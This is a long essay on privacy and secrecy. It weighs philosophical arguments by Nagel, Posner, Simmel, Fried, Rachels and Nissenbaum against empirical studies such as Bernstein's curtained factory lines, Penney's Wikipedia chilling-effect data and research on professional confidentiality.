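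None of this has to be dishonest. In a review of Nagel's *Concealment And Exposure*, Stephen D'Arcy explains that the conventions are public, so everyone understands what polite silence means. In the terms of Simpson's account of lying, a guest who says "how nice to see you" isn't asking anyone to rely on her word.

Hanson finds Nagel's explanation too idealistic. He thinks the conflicts that reticence avoids come mostly from other social rules. If Maggie's neighbours expect a betrayed wife to leave, and she would rather stay, she has to secretly tell her husband that she knows. But then why would a society have some rules that force people into fights and others that help them avoid fighting?

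His tentative answer is that the main function of privacy may be hypocrisy. In his account, early humans used language to enforce shared rules, punishing both people who broke a rule and people who failed to punish the rule-breakers. Cleverer people then learned to evade the rules together in secret and to discourage their friends from reporting them. People with strong allies benefited most, since few wanted to report them, while anyone could quietly report a rival. People who expected to escape a rule also had no reason to oppose making it stricter, so they could sound virtuous without expecting to follow it.

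This is a guess about prehistory, and even if it is right, a practice that began as a way of cheating can be worth keeping for another reason. Hanson himself allows that privacy may protect people from rules that have become too strict. Some of the conflicts also don't come from rules, since the review would hurt the writer at the party even in a society with no norms about reviews.

But Hanson is right to ask who benefits, as one of Nagel's own examples shows. In 1991, Anita Hill testified that Clarence Thomas, a nominee to the United States Supreme Court, had sexually harassed her when she worked for him. Thomas denied it. Nagel believed her but thought it was wrong to challenge the nomination on these grounds, because they were irrelevant to Thomas's fitness for office. That is hard to accept, because how a man treats his subordinates is relevant to whether he should have more power, and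 silence about it would let him avoid the accountability he owed to others. Nagel's argument works for feelings between rough equals at a party, but it would leave people unprotected when their boss benefits from the silence.

Nagel wants public institutions to leave private opinions alone, even racist and sexist ones. D'Arcy points out that this also shelters an employer who despises the women he employs. A defender of Nagel can answer that the law may punish the employer's actions without policing his opinions. That distinction is reasonable, provided that outsiders can get evidence of what he does, such as whom he promotes.

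### People who sell themselves

Posner's objection applies to concealment generally. A shopkeeper may not lie about his goods or leave out their faults. Posner argues that people also "sell" themselves as employees, friends and spouses, and that they hide facts the other party needs to judge what he is getting. For example, a worker may hide a serious illness from his employer, or a man may hide from his fiancée that he is sterile. Posner sees no economic reason for the law to help them. In 2005, he called such concealment "a species of fraud" and argued that the law should not help people hide their medical histories from insurance companies (quoted in Econlib, 2005).

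Posner doubts that people value being left alone as much as they claim. Passengers on aeroplanes often enjoy telling strangers all about themselves, but become reticent with friends, relatives and colleagues, who could use the information. (Mahon, by contrast, thought of the aeroplane as a place where convention excuses silence.) Posner takes this to suggest that people are usually reticent in order to get something out of others.

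His theory still protects some secrets. A buyer who has spent years learning about antique chairs may keep quiet about what one is worth, because he would not have bothered to learn if he had to share the profit with every seller. The owner of a house must disclose a hidden defect, because he learned of it simply by living there, with little or no effort or expense. By this test, a pregnant woman has no claim to conceal her pregnancy from her manager, since she also learned of it with almost no effort or expense.

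Posner also defends private conversation. Suppose Ann wants to warn Bill that Carl is unreliable. If Carl has a right to listen, Ann will choose her words more carefully and Bill will learn less. Carl will soon learn little too, because everyone will have become guarded. Posner therefore opposes most eavesdropping, although he thinks others should generally be able to discover "my ill health, evil temper, even my income" by less intrusive means.

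His discussion of conversation is close to an argument from autonomy. He cares about efficient communication, but the harm he describes is that people cannot say what they mean because of who is listening.

One reply is that Posner leaves out most of the subject. *Posner on privacy*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, points out that he considers privacy only as a means to other things, so his argument doesn't conflict with the view that privacy is valuable in itself. Posner more or less admits this. He treats privacy as a means because economists can't analyse tastes, and he leaves readers to decide whether this approach captures enough of reality.

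Posner's comparison of concealment to fraud also faces objections on its own terms. Fraud requires a false impression, and a woman who says nothing about her pregnancy gives her manager one only if he was entitled to assume she would have told him. But that entitlement is what's in dispute. Posner's later essay concedes that the motive for concealment isn't always disreputable.

His incentive argument also supports more privacy than he thinks. Someone can usually learn that she has a mild fever without any effort, but she has to choose to take a genetic test. If she must share the result with her insurer, she may decide not to take the test, and then neither of them will know what it would have shown.

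Finally, Posner assumes that people who uncover a fact will weigh it sensibly. The employers in Agan and Starr's experiment apparently misjudged how much they could infer from an applicant's race. But the experiment partly supports Posner, because hiding criminal records hurt black applicants who had none.

Posner's argument is strongest in the case of the fiancé who hides his sterility. If the woman wants children, she needs to know about it to decide how to live. His silence gives him more control over his life but leaves her with less control over hers, so anyone who defends it on grounds of autonomy must consider her autonomy too.

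### If everyone could watch everyone

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, would give up much secrecy so that citizens could watch those who watch them. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he described two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can see them, and there are cameras in police headquarters too. He argued that cameras would spread regardless of the law, and that trying to ban them would leave them in the hands of the powerful. He also argued that the risk of being caught would discourage people from staring at each other all day, as it usually keeps restaurant diners from staring at the next table.

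Benn's complaint about covert watching has less force in Brin's open city, where everyone knows that others may be looking, but other losses remain. Mayes observes in *Privacy in a Transparent Society* that nobody in a perfectly transparent society could control personal information, which seems to rule out a right to privacy. Courtesy might keep people from looking, as it does in a restaurant, but a person who relies on it still has to remember that they could look. According to Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2019* (2019), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon thought that our interest in privacy is an interest in having somewhere we don't have to think about being observed.

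A more serious difficulty is that seeing what someone does doesn't make a person his equal. Before 1958, a Chilean farm worker could probably have found out how his landlord voted, but it would have done him no good, because only the landlord had the power to evict. Brin could reply that in an open society the public would see the eviction and punish it, but the public would have to be stronger than the landlord and on the worker's side. Brin's proposal makes much more sense for the police, who already have power over the people watching them, than for tenants.

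### The curtain in the phone factory

It is easier to test whether people behave differently under observation than whether they are less autonomous, and either can happen without the other. A dieter who asks a friend to watch what he eats behaves differently because of her, but she is helping him do what he has decided to do. Benn's couple behave as they would have if nobody were there, although someone has interfered with their choice. Experiments on how people behave can still test part of Bok's case, the claim that people need to hide what they are doing in order to try things out.

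*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes such an experiment at the world's second largest mobile phone factory, in southern China. The company, which Bernstein calls Precision, had designed the factory so that managers could see everything. The floors had clear lines of sight, workers' hat colours showed their jobs, and whiteboards showed each line's hourly output.

Bernstein first sent in three Chinese-born undergraduates to work undercover as ordinary operators. Their new colleagues soon taught them "a ton of little tricks" for working faster, and told them to stop whenever a manager came into view. For example, workers labelling chip covers were officially supposed to stick on each label, fit the cover and then scan the boards. Instead, they scanned the labels on the roll and stuck them on in batches, which one student judged at least four times as fast. When an important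 visitor came, extra workers on the line hid in a rest area. A worker kept the whiteboard looking perfect by writing 240 every hour, whatever the line had really made.

The workers received a flat rate for each shift, so working faster earned them nothing extra. They hid their methods because explaining them was more trouble than it was worth, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty. A veteran employee said managers would ask how much an idea was worth and want data that workers didn't have.

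Ten months later, Bernstein returned with two more students, planning to test the effect of making the lines more visible. He changed his mind when a worker told one of the students that they could be much more productive with curtains around the whole line. The factory hung curtains around two randomly chosen lines for five months in 2009. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so Bernstein could compare four curtained line-shifts with 28 others making nearly the same product, a wireless data card.

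| Average output per hour, free of defects | Before the curtain | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtained lines | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| Other lines | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The difference between the two changes is 24.9 units an hour, or about 11.5 per cent of the curtained lines' earlier output. When Bernstein used hourly figures and allowed for lasting differences between lines and between days, the estimate fell to 14.5 units, or about 7 per cent.

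The workers gave three explanations, which they thought mattered about equally. They could adjust the line when something went wrong without an outsider blaming the adjustment for the problem. They could try new ideas before having to defend them, and the students counted 16 in the first week. They also lost less time to lookouts, play-acting and visitors who picked things up and chatted. On one line, where English error messages used to halt work until an engineer came, workers copied the messages down and a sympathetic manager translated them.

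Only two physical lines had curtains, so an unusual crew or a good line leader could have made a large difference. Bernstein also tried to rule out the possibility that workers did better because they felt special. The night shift believed that the curtain was for something the day shift was doing, and its output rose even more. But the crews swapped shifts about once a month, which weakens this safeguard. The workers also already had many ideas that the company had been failing to hear about, and a curtain around people without such ideas might only hide idleness.

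The result is only limited evidence about autonomy. The workers could still see each other, they installed screens showing their true output, and managers could walk in at any time. They had gained freedom to choose their own methods, which supports what Bok says about plans and action, but they used it to meet targets that somebody else had set. If they had used the curtain to rest, they might have been just as autonomous, but output would have fallen. An argument for privacy that relies on productivity therefore fails if a factory finds that cameras raise output more.

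The hiding bears more directly on Bok's claim. The workers already had a kind of privacy before the curtain went up, but they had to create it with codes and lookouts. This fits Dentith's suggestion that people turn to secrecy when they can't rely on others to respect their privacy. The workers also put on a show when they saw managers coming from a long way off, which fits the suggestion too but is awkward for Brin, because visibility on the factory floor was mutual.

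Bernstein's own method raises Benn's question. The workers in the first study didn't know that the new girl beside them was recording what they did for a Harvard researcher. When the student observers revealed themselves, the workers on one line applauded, and those on another laughed at the idea that their colleague was at university. Bernstein kept the workers' identities from their employer, and the workers don't seem to have resented the study. Benn could still object that they never had the chance to refuse to be observed.

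### Reading Wikipedia after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealing widespread internet surveillance. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether the news discouraged people from reading about sensitive subjects. A chilling effect is a reluctance to do something lawful for fear of what may follow, and many lawyers doubted that anyone could demonstrate one. The Supreme Court had held in 1972 that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm. One scholar of chilling effects thought the theory's assumptions about behaviour were probably unprovable, because we cannot observe what people would have said or read if nobody had been watching.

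Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016). He used an interrupted time series, a method that estimates the trend in traffic before an event, then checks whether traffic jumps away from that trend and whether the trend changes direction. He found both an immediate drop and a lasting change. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that traffic fell by nearly 30 per cent, and by more for topics that survey respondents rated as especially sensitive.

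A weakness of the design is that it had no comparison group of readers who hadn't heard the news, which reached everyone at about the same time. Penney's comparison of the terrorism articles with other groups of articles helps, but interest in terrorism also rises and falls with events. He had to deal separately with surges in traffic caused by war. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, two months before the disclosures, may have made traffic unusually high just before it fell. The larger drop for sensitive topics makes fear a more likely explanation, although those topics may also have been the most in the news.

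Page counts also can't show why a particular person stopped reading. A student who wants to know what "jihad" means, but doesn't look it up because someone might be keeping a list, has given up something she wanted and has less information to think with. This is a more direct loss of autonomy than anything in the factory. A student who has simply lost interest hasn't lost any autonomy, but the page count falls by one in both cases. Interviews might distinguish them, but the legal scholar Daniel Solove has pointed out that if a person's word is enough to establish a chilling effect, anyone can claim one.

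The surveillance began well before June 2013, but most readers didn't know about it until the disclosures, so they carried on as usual. Penney measured what happened to their reading after they found out. If Benn is right, the government may have been wronging them even before then, and no study of their reading could have detected that wrong.

### Living with a secret

The evidence so far suggests that people who can't conceal things lose some freedom to experiment and perhaps to read. But the people who conceal things in the psychologist Michael Slepian's studies don't seem especially free.

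Slepian, Chun and Mason, in *The Experience of Secrecy*, reported ten studies of what it is like to have a secret. According to Scientific American, their participants included 1,200 Americans questioned online and 312 picnickers. Earlier psychologists had concentrated on the strain of hiding things in conversation. Slepian and his colleagues found that people seldom had to do that, and that their minds wandered to the secret far more often when nobody was asking about it. Slepian (2024) writes that much of the experience of secrecy happens "on our own time, in our own heads". The more often people's minds wandered to the secret, the lower the well-being they reported. How often they had to conceal it made no difference once the researchers accounted for this mind-wandering.

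This complicates Bok's claim that secrecy supports a sense of identity. If a man can't stop thinking about a debt he has hidden from his wife, the secret has taken away some of his control over his own mind. *The Nature and Consequences of Mind-Wandering to Secrets* reports a two-week diary study of 240 people and a one-week study that questioned 207 people during their daily lives. Secrets that came to mind unbidden were associated with worse feelings, both at the time and about two hours later, but secrets that people chose to think about were not.

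The findings are mostly correlations, and a bad secret may cause both the brooding and the unhappiness. A hidden affair is likely to trouble someone more than a hidden birthday present. Even with the two-hour delay, a quarrel at breakfast could have caused both the thoughts and the low mood. Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019) suggest that successfully hiding a secret may feel like achieving a goal, while finding that it keeps coming to mind may feel like a sign that something is wrong.

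These studies also don't compare people who have secrets with people whose secrets others have exposed against their will. The man with the debt might feel better if he told his wife, but it doesn't follow that he would feel better if his bank told her or his whole street. Slepian believes the real burden is isolation, and Columbia Magazine reports that he found confessing to even one other person can help. To confess to just one person, the man has to be able to choose whom he tells.

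## Which relationships would full transparency destroy?

A man who tells his sister about a debt he has hidden from everyone else shows that he trusts her. If everyone already knew, he could still talk to her about the debt, but he wouldn't be confiding in her. Several philosophers and sociologists have concluded from cases like this that friendship, love and much of working life depend on people not knowing everything about each other.

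We can test this claim by imagining a world in which anyone can look up what anyone else has said, written or done, including medical records and conversations at home. Only thoughts stay hidden. This transparency would end a relationship if people could no longer do the things that make it that kind of relationship, but would only change the relationship if they could still do those things by other means.

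### Simmel on knowing and not knowing

The German sociologist Georg Simmel (1906), in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, pointed out that people can't deal with each other unless each knows something about the other. A teacher, for example, has to know roughly what a pupil has already learned. But every relationship also rests on some ignorance, and the proportion of knowledge to ignorance varies enormously. Simmel thought complete mutual transparency would change relationships in ways nobody could imagine, a more cautious claim than saying it would destroy them.

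Georg Simmel described confidence as a guess about what someone will do that is firm enough to act on. It requires some knowledge of the person, but complete knowledge would make it unnecessary. A merchant selling grain needs to know only that the buyer can pay, because he can rely on custom, institutions and public opinion for the rest. If he makes the buyer his business partner, he also needs to know the man's morals, how sociable he is, and whether he is daring or cautious.

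Full transparency would leave some room for trust, because records only cover the past. A woman who can look up everything her husband has ever done still has to trust that he will stay if she becomes ill, though she no longer has to trust his account of where he was last night.

Simmel's third idea is discretion, which means leaving alone whatever someone hasn't chosen to reveal, whether or not they are hiding it. He thought that poring over someone's every blush and unguarded word can be as wrong as listening at keyholes, although he admitted that people often can't help drawing conclusions.

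Colleagues rely heavily on discretion. When a woman returns from two weeks of sick leave, a tactful colleague says it is good to see her and doesn't ask what was wrong. Her colleagues can trust her based on a few facts, such as whether she meets deadlines. Eurozine's *What is there to lose?* warns that talking about too many private things can be fatal to a relationship that calls for more distance.

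Simmel allowed exceptions to discretion at work. A master hiring a servant could find out anything about her past, temperament or morals that bore on the decision, and she could do the same before accepting. This exception is broad enough to let a manager ask about pregnancy. Simmel thought people mostly had to judge for themselves where discretion ends, because no general norm could settle it.

In the ancient ideal of friendship, friends shared everything, including their possessions. Simmel suspected that modern people had become too unlike each other for this, and perhaps had too much to hide. They tend instead to have what he called differentiated friendships: one friend for sympathy, another for ideas, a third for religion, a fourth because of shared experiences. Each friend stays out of the parts of life that the friendship doesn't cover. Simmel thought these friendships could inspire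 just as much feeling and sacrifice. Still, a friend can keep too much back. Roessler (2013) points out that friendship also requires people to make themselves vulnerable and share their problems.

Simmel found marriage harder to assess. He asked whether spouses might belong to each other more fully if each kept something in reserve, and he blamed the failure of many marriages on a lack of discretion. He thought some people can safely reveal everything because they keep developing and always have something new to give, while other couples use up what they have and one day "face each other empty-handed". He also believed that people stay attractive to us partly because we can imagine what we don't know about them.

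Simmel cited no evidence about actual marriages, and Marx and Muschert (2009), in *Simmel on secrecy*, treat his ideas as principles to guide later research. His reasoning also suggests that some couples need no secrets. If two people stay interested in each other because both keep changing, full transparency won't bore them, since it can't reveal who they will become. Spouses also owe each other some facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bioethicists commonly oppose hiding a contagious condition from people who might catch it, and a spouse is usually the first person at risk.

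### Something to give, and someone to be

The legal scholar Charles Fried explained why closeness might require control over information. His argument has three steps:

1. To be intimate with someone is to share information with her that one doesn't share with everyone, and that one has a right to share with nobody.
2. People can share information in this way only if they control who receives it.
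3. Privacy is that control, so without privacy there can be no intimacy.

Fried writes that privacy creates the "moral capital which we spend in friendship and love". A man who tells his sister about his debt gives her something, because he could have kept it from her.

Fried made a related argument about released offenders who have to wear electronic monitors. A man can know that others trust him only if he could betray them unobserved, and the monitor removes that possibility. This applies Simmel's point about confidence to the person being trusted.

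The philosopher James Rachels considered a wider range of relationships, many of them not intimate. His central claim, quoted in Malloggi (2017), links control over access to ourselves with our ability to keep up "different sorts of social relationships with different people". People tell a spouse and an employer different things and behave differently towards them. Rachels thought these differences partly define the relationships. He therefore rejected the idea that a man who is playful with his children and formal with his staff must be pretending with one or the other.

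Rachels asked his readers to imagine two close friends who can never be alone because an acquaintance is always with them. They can keep saying intimate things in front of someone who has no business hearing them, or they can say only what suits the acquaintance. If they choose the second, Rachels argued, they will eventually stop being close friends.

### A patient, a manager and a friend

Suppose Ruth manages a team of eight in an insurance office. She takes lithium and sees a psychiatrist for bipolar disorder. Her oldest friend is Dan.

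On Tuesday she tells her psychiatrist that she stopped taking her tablets for ten days because they made her feel dull, and that she has begun to find being with Dan tiring. On Wednesday she gives Tom, a struggling member of her team, an appraisal that mentions two real strengths and one thing he must improve. That evening she tells Dan about the tablets and says that Tom is driving her mad. She has lied to nobody, but she has presented herself differently in each conversation.

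If all three could see everything, Tom would read that Ruth finds him maddening and that she had recently been off her medication when she appraised him. He might reasonably wonder whether the appraisal was fair, and he would find it hard to believe her next compliment. Dan would learn that he tires her. The psychiatrist would learn least, because Ruth had already told her the important things, though she could check the story about the tablets against the pharmacy's records.

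Ruth then starts to edit what she says, because she is in the position of Rachels's two friends. If she stays frank with Dan, she humiliates Tom, but if she talks as she would in front of Tom, she spends the evening speaking to Dan as a manager. She tells the psychiatrist that she feels fine. The pharmacy's records still show that she missed a prescription, but not why, and if she explained the reason, her whole team could find out.

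Her staff benefit, however, because they can check whether she treats them alike, and whether the colleague she praises most is also the one she has lunch with. Dan loses the compliment of hearing things first, but he can still come round at eleven at night when she can't sleep.

A real case resembles Ruth's. The novelist Milan Kundera, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how the Czechoslovak police broadcast the private conversations of a man named Prochazka as a radio serial in 1970 or 1971. Over drinks with a professor, Prochazka had sworn, told dirty jokes and been rude about his friends. The broadcasts discredited him at once, and listeners only gradually decided that the scandal was what the police had done.

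Kundera's story is about one man and a hated regime. In Ruth's world everyone's conversations are open, so people might learn to make allowances for what others say to their friends, as Prochazka's listeners eventually did. Tom would find this harder, because the rude remarks are about him.

### Is it the information or the care?

The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman thought that Fried and Rachels had misunderstood intimacy. He objected that they treat personal information like a commodity, worth more because few people have it. But patients often tell a psychoanalyst things they would hesitate to tell a lover, and this doesn't make their relationship with the analyst the more intimate one. Even two analysts who treated each other might not be close, since they could lack a particular kind of caring, a wish to share their lives because each matters to the other.

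Dan's friendship with Ruth fits Reiman's view. He is her friend because he comes round at eleven at night, and he would be just as much her friend if the accounts department also knew about the lithium. A mother's love for her baby is an even clearer case, since the baby can withhold nothing from her. Simmel observed that people prize things partly because others can't have them, like children who boast of knowing something their friends don't. He also thought it was a mistake to infer that secret things must be important. Scarcity may therefore explain why a confidence feels precious, but that doesn't show that friendship depends on it.

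But Fried's definition has a second part, the right to tell nobody. In her memoir *Hunger*, Roxane Gay wrote publicly for the first time about a rape she suffered at twelve. The information is no longer scarce, since anyone can buy the book, yet telling it still seems intimate. One reason may be that she was free not to tell it. Full transparency would remove that freedom. A defender of Fried can keep the claim about control without the claim about scarcity.

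People also have a reason to want privacy that is unrelated to disclosing information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Gerstein argued, much as Nagel did about sex and grief, that people need to be free from observation to experience intimacy spontaneously and without shame. Reiman's objection doesn't apply to this argument, since even a couple who care deeply for each other may need to be unobserved. Reiman also saw value in privacy, which he considered a social practice through which people acknowledge that each person's life is her own.

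Julie Inness also made care central, but she used it to define privacy. In her dissertation, *A Response to Some Philosophical Questions About Privacy* (1989), she argued that something is intimate for a person if it draws its meaning and value from her love, liking or care. A kiss, for example, is intimate because it expresses affection. Privacy, on her account, is control over decisions about intimate matters. Inness thought it was valuable because it respects people as emotional beings, not because it promotes relationships. Exposing Ruth's evenings with Dan would therefore wrong her even if it didn't damage the friendship.

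Gunkel, in *What is Intimacy?*, finds a dilemma in Inness's account of intimacy. Mild affection can't be enough, because bringing doughnuts to the office out of liking for one's colleagues isn't intimate. But requiring something deeper would exclude exchanges that do seem intimate. In one of Gunkel's examples, a lost traveller bursts into tears on a Japanese train and then talks for an hour with a stranger who helps him. In another, a woman at an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting recounts the lowest moments of her life and goes home without socialising with anyone.

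Gunkel suggests starting from the person instead. Some features of a person are intimate because the person is inclined to hide them and because they matter to how the person sees themselves. Intimate acts expose these features, and intimate relationships consist largely of such acts. On this account, full transparency wouldn't abolish intimacy. People could still want to hide the same things but would be unable to, so strangers would constantly force intimacy on them.

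Rachels argued in 1975 that people need control over personal information to keep their relationships distinct. Companies have collected vastly more of this information since then, so his theory seems to predict that people's relationships with friends, colleagues and spouses will have begun to grow more alike. Norman Mooradian, who has reassessed the theory, argues that data collection won't have this effect because the data lack the context that Rachels cared about. A pharmacy's record that Ruth bought lithium, for example, is very different from Ruth telling Dan about it at the kitchen table.

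He is probably right about databases, but they are a weak test. Ruth has no friendship with the pharmacy, and Tom can't normally read its files. Full transparency would let him read them and also listen to the conversation at the kitchen table.

### What would end and what would only change

A lot depends on whether people would look, as it did in Brin's open city, so discretion would matter more than ever. Dan has no need to read what Ruth tells her psychiatrist and a good reason to leave it alone. But if the rest of the team is reading Ruth's conversations to learn what she thinks of them, Tom would risk his job by being the only one who isn't.

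Marriages and close friendships would mostly change rather than end, because the people in them usually wish each other well and can agree not to pry. Simmel observed that people in small communities live too close together to keep many secrets. Such people have always married and made friends. But Simmel thought these communities also make their members more alike and dislike any peculiarity that would need hiding. Under full transparency, friendships might survive while friends became more cautious and conventional. If thoughts were visible too, even their survival would be doubtful, for the reasons Nagel gave about unspoken grievances.

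Working relationships would change more. Managers would have to be much fairer or much blander. Buyers and sellers could still trade, but they couldn't bluff. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £300,000 for a house, the seller would take as little as £260,000, and both have told their spouses. Each could look up what the other said, so they would have to argue openly about how to divide the £40,000 difference.

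Full transparency would end the relationship between a person and her confidant, because a confidant is someone who could pass on what he has heard and doesn't. Citron (2019), in *Why Sexual Privacy Matters for Trust*, writes that intimacy develops only if partners trust each other to treat what they reveal with discretion and care. If everyone already knew what Ruth told Dan, he could still listen with sympathy, but he would have nothing to keep to himself and so couldn't be her confidant.

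The conversation on the train would end too, because the traveller can talk freely only while the stranger has no connection with the rest of his life. If his family can look the conversation up, he is also telling them whatever he tells the stranger. Alcoholics Anonymous would end for the same reason, as would therapy and legal advice in anything like their present form.

Many differentiated friendships would also end. Two choir members whose politics would appal each other can keep singing together as long as neither looks into the other's opinions. Under full transparency, any one member could look and tell the whole choir. Some friendships would become fuller as a result, but many people would lose a friend they had liked for years.

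### Contextual integrity

Fried's and Inness's accounts work best for intimate information. Suppose a camera records Ruth's car entering the hospital car park every second Thursday. Parking in a public car park is not intimate, but Tom could infer a good deal from the dates. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998) argued that a theory of privacy must also cover information that is "neither intimate nor sensitive" and comes from public spheres.

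Her later theory, contextual integrity, generalises Rachels's point about relationships. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A flow that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. A full description of a flow specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition on which the sender passes it on. The table describes three letters that Ruth's psychiatrist might write.

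| Parameter | Letter to her family doctor | Letter to her employer | Letter to her employer at Ruth's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist |
| Recipient | Family doctor | Employer | Employer |
| Subject | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth |
| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Condition of transmission | In confidence, for her treatment | Without her consent | With her consent, to arrange time off |

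The first letter follows the norms of medicine. The second contains the same fact but breaks those norms, because the recipient and the conditions for sharing it have changed. The third also goes to Ruth's employer, but it is acceptable because she asked for it. The psychiatrist could also change the type of information and write only that Ruth needs every second Thursday afternoon off. If the letter mentioned that Ruth's mother had the same illness, the mother would become a second subject, and she has not agreed to any disclosure.

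Whether a disclosure breaches confidentiality also depends on who makes it. Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits* gives the example of a patient who announces on social media that he is in hospital with appendicitis. The hospital would still breach confidentiality if it confirmed this to callers. A theory based only on whether information is secret could not explain why, because the patient had already made the information public.

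In these terms, full transparency makes everyone a recipient of all information and removes every condition on sharing it. It therefore affects Ruth both as a manager and as a patient, although only some of what it exposes is intimate.

One serious objection is that the existing norms of a setting may be unjust. According to Simmel, a master in 1906 could properly ask about a servant's morals before hiring her. If the norms of the time decide what is acceptable, he did her no wrong, however humiliating his questions were. The norms of family life, which a neighbour would have broken by reporting a beating, have done more damage. As the feminist legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued, they helped to hide violence against women by encouraging the state to stay out of the home.

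Another form of the objection concerns new technology. Simon, in *Rethinking Privacy*, complains that defenders of privacy have a "sentimental disposition toward past convention" that obscures what new technologies could do for order and justice. If any flow of information that departs from custom counts as a violation, a useful new flow counts as one merely because it is new. Custom may also be less settled than the theory requires. Coll (2012), in *The social dynamics of secrecy*, draws on Simmel to argue that in every interaction people redraw the boundary between what to disclose and what to conceal.

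Nissenbaum answers that existing norms have only a presumption in their favour. Someone can defeat it by showing that a different flow would better serve the purposes of the setting, or values such as fairness and freedom. This deals with the beating, since a husband hitting his wife serves no purpose of family life. It also explains why the psychiatrist's unrequested letter would be wrong even if such letters became normal practice, because patients who expected them would avoid psychiatrists. But these judgements rest on claims about what families and medicine are for. The five parameters help people notice that a flow has changed, but people need other arguments to judge whether the change is for the worse.

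Women can also have strong reasons to defend the norms that MacKinnon criticised. The philosopher Anita Allen accepted that privacy can shield abuse but opposed abandoning it, since that would open the home to complete scrutiny by the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of compulsory drug tests for pregnant women, with the results going to the police. A beaten wife may want the police to learn what happened at home, but a pregnant patient probably doesn't want them to receive her test results. A norm that simply keeps the police out of homes and clinics doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it applies regardless of what the woman herself wants.

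## When should a professional break a confidence?

A confidentiality rule that keeps the police out of clinics also protects a patient who tells his psychologist that he is going to kill a woman he knows. Keeping his secret endangers the woman, who wasn't there to hear the threat and never agreed to the rule.

Professionals also benefit from secrecy. Bok wrote in *The Limits of Confidentiality* (1983) that doctors, lawyers and priests have traditionally accepted a duty to keep confidences. Accountants, bankers and social workers now claim one too, partly to reinforce their standing as professionals. A profession's enthusiasm for the duty is therefore weak evidence that its clients need it.

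### Bok's four grounds

Bok defends professional confidentiality on four grounds, which Lee (2011), in *Four Arguments for Confidentiality*, summarises:

- People should control information about themselves, both to keep their privacy and to guard against danger.
- People may share their secrets as well as keep them, because relationships are valuable.
- Someone who pledges silence gives up part of his freedom to speak, and so owes the other person silence.
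- Professional confidentiality is useful to individuals and to society, which gives a professional's pledge more weight than ordinary loyalty has.

A patient's interest in controlling his personal information does little to justify silence about his plan to kill someone. His feelings about the woman are his own business, but the plan concerns her life at least as much as his. If control over information matters because it helps people guard against danger, her claim to know about the plan is stronger than his claim to keep it secret.

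The value of relationships gives the psychologist a reason to keep listening and not to report every angry remark, but it is also a reason to protect the woman, whose death would end all of her relationships.

The pledge is harder to dismiss, because the patient relied on it when he spoke. Still, by promising silence the psychologist can give up his own freedom to speak, but not the woman's claim to a warning, if she has one. He does wrong the patient if he promises absolute secrecy and then breaks the promise, which is a reason not to make it.

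The usefulness of confidentiality remains the strongest reason for silence, because silence may be better even for the woman. If violent men expect psychologists to report them, they may stay away, and then nobody will treat them or know whom to warn. But whether they would stay away is a question of fact, and if they would not, usefulness could be a reason for disclosure instead.

### Evidence that never comes into being

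In June 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen. She said he was about to stab someone, but his relatives said he was unarmed. Afterwards she had about fifty counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a clinical social worker. Allen's family sued and asked for Beyer's notes. Redmond and Beyer refused to hand them over even when the judge ordered it, so he told the jurors they could presume the notes were unfavourable to Redmond. They awarded the family $545,000.

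In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 7–2 to recognise a psychotherapist's privilege, which keeps what patients say in therapy out of evidence. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that therapy works only if patients talk frankly about things that could disgrace them, which they will do only if they expect the therapist to keep quiet. If courts could force therapists to talk, patients would say less, particularly those who already expected a lawsuit. Courts would then damage therapy and gain little evidence, since what Stevens called "unspoken 'evidence'" is no more use to a court than privileged evidence.

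A lower court had wanted judges to weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case. Stevens rejected this because a patient has to decide what to say long before any judge weighs the two. If she can't predict the result, she will be as guarded as if there were no privilege.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. He thought his colleagues had ignored that the privilege would sometimes prevent someone with a good claim or defence from proving it. He also asked how therapy had become a thriving practice before the privilege existed: "Were the patients paying money to lie to their analysts all those years?" He added that most people would miss their mothers' advice more than a therapist's, yet a mother has to testify. He saw no injustice in making an officer choose between the benefits of confessing and the benefits of denying it if she had shot someone without reason.

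Scalia's historical point counts against any claim that therapy would collapse without the privilege. It doesn't show that everyone would keep talking, because therapy could thrive even if police officers who had killed someone avoided it. The facts of the case are also a problem for Stevens, since Redmond went to fifty sessions, and so created some evidence, before any federal court had promised to protect them. But Illinois law did protect conversations with social workers, and she may have relied on that. Neither justice had good figures on how many patients a promise of secrecy affects.

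### What teenagers would tell a doctor

Ford and colleagues tested the question in a randomised experiment, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997). They played a recording of a visit to the doctor to 562 pupils at three suburban high schools in California. The pupils heard one of three versions, chosen at random. In one the doctor promised complete confidentiality, in another he promised it with exceptions, and in the third he didn't mention it. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire.

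| What the doctor promised | Pupils willing to see that doctor again |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% (93 of 175) |
| Confidentiality with exceptions | 62% (122 of 196) |
| Complete confidentiality | 72% (137 of 190) |

Promises also made pupils more willing to talk about sex, drugs and mental health, though the effect was smaller. The share who were willing rose from 39 per cent among those who heard no promise to 46.5 per cent among those who heard either kind, so more than half were unwilling even with a promise.

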